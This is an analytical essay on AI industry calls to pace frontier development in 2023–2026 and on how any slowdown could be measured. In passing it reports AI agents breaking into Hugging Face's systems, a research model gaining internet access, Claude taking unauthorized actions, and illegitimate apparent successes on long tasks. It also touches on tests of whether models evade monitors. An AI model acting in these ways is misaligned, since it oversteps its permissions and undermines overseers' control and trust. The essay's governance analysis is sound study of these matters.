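The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts could audit. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had come.

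The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list eventually reached 31,810 names. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year he signed.

Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. They agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The three men were therefore publicly warning in 2023 that AI might end humanity, though the statement did not call for slower development.

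Many specialists already accepted that developers should stop under some conditions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts. In that survey, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and people with very different ideas of what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous could all agree with the statement.

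In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon all signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

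The 2025 statement shows that worry about AI had spread well beyond the field. But the heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign it, and their companies carried on with their work, so it can't be used to date a change inside the industry.

### January to July 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January, described AI's dangers at length but called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as fast. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down together, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going.

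Amodei did see room for "a slight moderation". Democracies could hold their rivals back for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making machines, then use the lead to build more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but its remedies on pace were mild, amounting to limited rules for the time being.

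By June, Amodei was less satisfied with mild remedies. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies such as transparency laws, chip export controls and better data about jobs. These had felt like all that was possible, he said, but they were not enough. The same month, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development.

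Hassabis followed on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay proposing a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would set tests, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was open-weight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Start-up and university models below the thresholds would be exempt.

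Most of this concerns the release of models, and a 30-day review would do little to slow a company already using its model internally to build the next one. Hassabis mentions pace only once, saying that the body could take on more powers if the situation became serious enough, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This was still new for the head of a leading company, because it proposed a specific kind of institution that could slow all the leading companies down.

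Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other lab leaders on his proposed global AI watchdog, and hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Nadella praised the plan. Altman also proposed a U.S.-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics fear such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and staff to comply.

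### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

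Many of these signatories ran frontier research, unlike the people who signed in 2023 and 2025. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and Amodei and several of his co-founders. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

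Reported numbers of signatories differ because the count kept growing after launch. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the launch-day count of 1,134. The site later showed 1,171, and by the next afternoon the total had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The programmer Willison recorded 1,324 in early August.

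The signatories were a small share of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a launch-day tally by Andrew Trask, which compares the names on the site with the number of employees on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The count is rough, and people who didn't sign may have agreed or may never have seen the petition, so we can't infer from the statement what most employees thought. Mowshowitz argues that the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would explain why so many well-known researchers appear on a list that covers about 4% of the three companies' staff.

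He also thinks the support was so wide because of the wording. A person could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, using the word "pause", or endorsing any particular account of how AI might kill people. The signatories' comments support this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it.

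Sawyer and Gao would vote differently on almost any actual proposal to slow AI. Their signatures show that they both wanted the option to slow it, so it would be wrong to count the list's 1,324 signatures as votes to slow frontier AI development.

OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, while Anthropic supported the statement outright. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

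### Twelve September

In early September, people inside and outside the companies began asking for more than tools. On 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a pacing framework immediately by mutual agreement, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two days later, Pachocki said that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to Business Standard. He thought the industry would have to make its safety work keep up with that acceleration, or coordinate to slow down when necessary. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, then promised that the company would advocate international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Two researchers had also recently resigned from Anthropic over safety.

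Amodei's essay of 12 September therefore arrived when the subject was already open. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside testers lasting access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
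- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to help.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other complied. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might be part of this.

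Anthropic committed that day only to letting in evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company is slowing down, but a company could let them in and still speed up. The steps that would change the speed of frontier AI development all depended on others.

The new essay also had more in common with January's than its reception suggested. Amodei still thought that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. In January he expected that lead to allow a slight moderation. By September he thought it worth using for a real slowdown, and he wanted the whole industry to start one.

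Amodei's rivals responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He published his essay at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is consistent with the absence of xAI's staff from the employees' list in July, but Musk did sign the 2023 letter.

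Nadella followed on 13 September. He backed evaluators and a faster spread of AI's benefits, welcomed "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and insisted that a handful of companies must not control the rules, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026). Two days later he compared agents that hack into systems to a database fault that loses customers' data, and said engineers should stop, fix it and carry on. The comparison appears in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview. Nadella's position is close to Huang's, though the press usually counted Nadella among the supporters of a slowdown and Huang among the opponents.

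Altman also qualified his support. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that he said AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have real costs. This is pacing in Eth's sense. Altman also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, so he accepted at least one part of the plan that outsiders could check. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

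### Five principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law, with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a new frontier model or first used it internally, and again when they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants the rules to be mandatory because a single company that broke ranks could endanger the public, however careful the others were.

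The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Under it, a model much more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the period as about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

A fixed wait like this would slow today's research mildly, but it would greatly slow the runaway process that Amodei fears. Suppose a company needs six months to build each new generation of models and can do no useful work during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each generation take between a third and a half longer. If AI systems could build their successors in two weeks, the same wait would make each generation take five to seven times as long. In practice the company could keep working with its older models, so the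 effect would be smaller in both cases.

The fifth principle, pacing, sets no numerical limit. Regulators could halt the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Companies that met the standards easily could go as fast as before, so how much the law slowed them would depend on how demanding the standards were. Amodei's principles leave that to whoever writes the standards.

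Still, his position had changed a lot between January, when he recommended limited rules while people gathered evidence, and November, when he wanted a government that could stop his own company from training a model.

### New beliefs, or new willingness to speak?

People in the industry may have changed their minds in 2026, or they may have begun to say what they already thought. Knowing which happened would help identify the cause, because new evidence of danger would mainly change what people believed, whereas a petition, an election or an upcoming share sale could change what they gained or lost by speaking openly.

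Three of the four leaders who spoke on 12 September had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the belief that AI might be catastrophic was clearly not new. Staff seem to have shared it. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote as though he was confirming something colleagues already knew.

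Beliefs about how soon the danger would arrive seem to have changed. Amodei says his have, and some of the July signatories said the same. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Stephanie Chan of Google, who had spent ten years in the field, wrote that progress had surprised her "again and again", no matter how often she revised her predictions.

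But Amodei said in June that weaker policies had felt like all that was possible. He already thought those policies inadequate and supported them because he saw no chance of more. If he and others reasoned this way, they could have become bolder without any new fear, as soon as they saw that others would listen.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, everyone has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before they will act too. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will sign a petition alone, and somebody with a threshold of 5 will sign once five others have. If *F*(*n*) is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower, and *n* people have signed so far, then *F*(*n*) people will have signed by the next round. The process stops when

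*F*(*n*) = *n*.

If ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the boldest signs first, and each signature prompts the next until all ten have signed. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the boldest would sign. The two groups hold almost the same opinions, yet an observer would see unanimity in the first and a lone eccentric in the second.

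Finally, suppose a new incident frightens the most reluctant researcher in the silent group so badly that she would now sign even if no one else had. Her threshold falls from 9 to 0. The table shows how many people have signed after each round.

| Round | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | The same silent group after one person changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
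| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The incident led nine more people to sign but changed only one person's mind. The other eight signed because they would no longer be alone in doing so. A sudden wave of statements is therefore poor evidence of how many people changed their beliefs, even when a real change of belief started it.

The July signatories described something like this. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two rival researchers might each want a joint slowdown but assume that the other would take advantage of one. A public list with both their names on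 it would help them in a way that private conversations with a journalist would not. Gao similarly thought that nobody was willing to stop alone. In a single comment, Chan cited both surprise at the evidence and the example of prominent leaders, including Hassabis, who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

The signatories' comments are limited evidence of why they signed, because people choose the reasons they give in public and only 76 of the 1,171 had left a comment. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories, 267 of 1,134, kept their names off the *Pacing the Frontier* list. They agreed with the request but thought it risky or unwise to say so openly, which suggests that support had grown faster than people's willingness to voice it.

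Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Under the threshold model, the reason would be that Amodei's own signature made it safe for his employees to sign. It could equally be that Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI.

Most people signed the petition while it was circulating privately, before they could read about it in the news. The list grew by only 190 names, or 17%, between launch day and early August. This is evidence against a bandwagon effect driven purely by publicity. If signatures did encourage many more signatures, that happened inside the companies, where colleagues could ask each other who had signed.

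The nine hours of 12 September look more like Granovetter's cascade. Musk can't have formed a new view of AI's dangers in the hour after he read Amodei's essay. He, Altman and Hassabis must already have held most of their views, and the essay made them less risky to state, because a leader who agreed with Amodei was no longer proposing to fall behind alone. But the cascade was short, since Hassabis had raised a coordinated slowdown in July and OpenAI had done so only days before 12 September. The leaders were also all exposed to the same incidents and the same approaching election, so they could have spoken at about the same time without influencing one another.

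A few people, Amodei among them, seem to have first come to think that the danger was much closer than they had believed. Many others, who already thought that the industry might have to slow down, then seem to have spoken up because they would no longer be alone in saying so. The evidence isn't good enough to say how many people belong in each group.

### What can be dated

Before September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed about a great deal, but none of them was publicly asking the industry to slow down right away. Musk came closest, because he signed the 2023 letter, but xAI had not yet released a model when he did. The end of this public consensus can be dated unusually exactly, to 12 September, when the heads of four competing companies endorsed a slower pace. They were only a few people, but a few prominent defectors are enough to end a consensus.

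The change ended an agreement about what to say. Anthropic had admitted in 2023 that it might prefer a far slower transition to advanced AI, so at least one company had never privately believed that faster was better.

A new consensus in favour of slowing down cannot be dated, because none had formed. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected the idea, Nadella supported it in terms that Huang could almost have accepted, and Berkowitz found nobody in China who had changed their mind in a similar way. Even the four leaders who agreed had not settled how much to slow frontier development, how to measure the slowdown, or who would enforce it.

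## Checking whether development has slowed

A fair check compares what the AI companies did with what they promised, which was less than the headlines suggested. In September, Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Altman said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. No company promised to stop releasing models, so a new model in October doesn't break a promise. A pause in August doesn't count as keeping one either, because it came before the calls to slow down.

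Whether development has slowed is a separate question, and the answer can change with the measure.

### Capability scores

The simplest measure of capability is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the highest score they can get. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The small gain after 2023 is weak evidence that progress slowed, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can get much above 93% without cheating.

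Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, as hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, explains. Exam designers use the same method to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its basic form, a model with capability *C* answers this share of a benchmark's questions correctly:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Once *C* is far above *D*, the share is close to 1 and hardly moves, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks to tell strong models apart.

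On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later raised the record to 166. By late November, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had moved to the top.

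A single score doesn't show which abilities are growing. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research might care more about the software engineering scores. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

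The public index also leaves out models that companies have not released. Anthropic has its own version, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and METR used that version to estimate that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. The two sets of scores have too few tests in common for a direct comparison.

### The length of tasks

METR also measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This is more relevant to automated research, because an agent that can complete a day's work alone can take over jobs that an agent limited to ten-minute tasks can't.

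The measure is very imprecise, though. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models in early 2026 could complete half of the tasks that took people about 12 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. A figure at the bottom of that range could double three times and still fall within it. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time, the task length fell to about an hour and a half. METR also found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate.

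In October 2026, METR's file listed a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, down from the 14.5 hours first reported. That revision is larger than any effect a pause of a few weeks could plausibly have had.

### Release dates

Release dates are public, and companies released many models after 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It released Claude Haiku 5.5 in between, and Willison (2026) wrote about it on 7 October. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon shortly before Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT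 Work* (2026).

Some of these models advanced the frontier. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a demanding coding benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, and overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Anthropic's release schedule doesn't seem to have slowed either. Epoch AI's table lists seven Claude models between the start of February and the end of July, one every 26 days. In the 79 days from 12 September to the end of November, Anthropic released at least three, which is again one every 26 days. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, so counting names would give four.)

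A company can release fewer models without slowing development, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing. A release is also poor evidence of what a company was doing that week, because training and testing take months. Developers had probably done most of the work on November's models before Amodei published his essay.

### Training compute

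Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, appeals to regulators because a developer can work it out before starting. But it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and each year researchers find methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the law was passed.

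In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had assumed much more computation. Anthropic had called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (in Chinese) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

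A lower threshold would cover more models for a while, until better methods brought models below that one too. McCandlish still considers compute an essential input to AI research, and there is no sign of restraint in its supply. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Companies use those chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so the figure is better evidence of what developers could do than of what they did.

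### Pretraining loss

In November Pachocki suggested pacing the frontier by how well models predict text. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next, its average loss over *N* pieces is

−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

Researchers often convert the loss into "perplexity", which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on this and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

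Loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods that training compute doesn't, because a more efficient method lowers loss without more compute. Loss also showed progress at the frontier speeding up. Mowshowitz notes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about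 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

A limit could also change what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two of Kaplan's worries: that companies would push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and that they would use the wait to find better ways to train. The second worry is a problem for any limit on a single stage of training. If researchers double the efficiency of pre-training while they wait, the next run starts from a better position than it would have without the limit, and developers recover some of the lost time.

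A loss limit could still be useful despite Kaplan's objections. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that it would do good, though less than other proposals, and that it could form part of a better system. The paper adds that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that had never learned the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but might be just as capable in other ways.

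Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would check the figures for models that the public can't use. This seems better than any single limit, because a company that held down one number by moving its effort elsewhere would probably raise another. But a combination is harder to turn into a rule, since someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

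### AI's share of research

Anthropic had already published three measures, one of which was AI's share of its research (Claude led 26% of the work). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect all these numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing. They are useful mainly as a baseline. For instance, Anthropic found that 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July, according to Infobae. If pacing means giving safety work time to catch up, that share might rise.

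Measuring AI's share of research is difficult because people have to decide what counts as leading a piece of work. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them have a different problem, which is that they may not show how much faster AI is improving. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

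Both figures could be right. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speedup on 55% of the work doubles the overall pace, and the other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR found their answers hard to interpret. Either way, the figures were still rising in the autumn.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI first paused in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and tests. In November, the company disclosed that it had also paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained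 limited internet access.

Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, where they had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. In August, while some of this was going on, Anthropic was saying that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

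Anthropic then delayed pre-training by six weeks and adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The table shows the most progress each dated pause could have prevented, on the false assumption that all progress stopped during the pause and would otherwise have continued at 14 ECI points a year.

| Pause | Length | Share of a year | Most it could cost, in ECI points |
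|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 3.8% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, pre-training delay | 42 days or more | 11.5% or more | 1.6 or more |

The actual losses were almost certainly smaller. If the work that OpenAI stopped in September accounted for half of its progress, the pause set it back by about 0.2 points. Researchers may also have used the time to analyse old results or prepare new runs, and moved faster afterwards.

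OpenAI's new monitoring is less noticeable but may slow the company more. It adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If that work is a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the company loses as much compute each year as it would by switching everything off for 17 days. Altman described this kind of slowdown in September.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pre-training start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. These are good objections, but there is some outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had put off a pre-training run by more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that something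 was really delayed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to close this gap. Anthropic plans to bring them in from several organisations, and Amodei wrote that it had begun working with them by the end of November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to let in at least some form of embedded evaluator.

Both companies have done something toward the main promise. But Mowshowitz thinks neither has delivered the employee-like access they offered, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and awkward.

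METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how such a check can go wrong. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, McCandlish wrote on X that the study began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and is separate from it. METR saw internal test scores, compute figures and staff surveys, did about 15 interviews, and then gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic made heavy redactions, and told METR that it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

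That worry is convenient for the company, but it is also reasonable, because a detailed account of why a company is moving so fast would help its competitors catch up. Evaluators may therefore be able to tell the public whether a company has slowed down, but not give most of their reasons. How far the public can trust their conclusion will depend on whether the company can stop them from publishing it. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material.

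### Before and after 12 September

The dates don't support news reports that implied METR's finding contradicted Amodei's call for a slower pace. METR compared the year to October 2026 with earlier years, and only about seven weeks of that year came after his essay, so it mostly measured the acceleration he was complaining about.

The public ECI allows a more direct comparison, though a weak one. In the six months to 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the record rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 168.7 by 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166, and the two models then at the top of the index had scored higher, so the frontier was at most about 2.7 points behind its trend and may not have been behind at all.

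A gap of that size means very little. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 161.06 in one Epoch AI table and 162 in Lee's comparison, a difference of about three weeks of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI also switched to a new statistical method in 2026, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes, so a careful comparison would take every score from the same version of the index.

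New records also come at irregular intervals, which makes short periods misleading even when the scores are accurate.

| Period between records | Rise in the record | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August to 7 October 2025 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 7 October to 18 November 2025 | 2.77 | 24 |
| 5 March to 23 April 2026 | 3.16 | 24 |
| 23 April to 9 June 2026 | 0.77 | 6 |

If Amodei had published his essay on 7 August 2025, capability growth would have appeared to drop by almost 90% over the next two months, and people might well have credited him with the slowdown. Six weeks later, growth would have appeared to pick up again, and they would have accused the companies of breaking their word.

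Even a large slowdown would take a long time to detect. Suppose growth had halved on 12 September, from 14 points a year to 7. By 17 November the record would have been only 1.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If two scores each have an error like Fable 5's, and the errors are independent, the gap would have to reach about 5.5 points before we could be fairly confident that it wasn't noise, which would take more than nine months. Using many models would shorten the wait, as would the fact that some errors affect all models alike, but we could still conclude very little from two months of data.

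### The missing comparison

Better data would not settle the matter alone, because nobody knows how fast AI development would have gone without the calls.

The obvious substitute is the earlier trend, but there is more than one to choose from. At 14 points a year, the record should have reached 168.7 by 17 November. If the whole frontier had been speeding up as much as Anthropic's internal models, the record should have reached about 174. If the real figure was 169, development had not slowed relative to the first trend, but relative to the second the frontier had grown only a little more than half as fast as expected. Defenders of the companies can therefore use the second trend to argue that development slowed, while critics can use the first to argue that it didn't.

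Another approach is to compare companies that backed pacing with companies that didn't. If only the first group slowed down, that would be decent evidence that pacing had an effect. Chinese developers are an imperfect comparison group because they learn a great deal from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. A slowdown in America would therefore probably slow them too, and the comparison would understate the effect of pacing.

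The best comparison would use a company's own plans. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would score. If evaluators recorded a forecast like that and the planned training dates before a company announced a delay, they could later check how far the company had fallen short of its plans. A company could still inflate its forecasts to look restrained, so evaluators would also have to check whether it had used the same forecasts to order chips and hire staff.

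## Choosing tests that can tell the explanations apart

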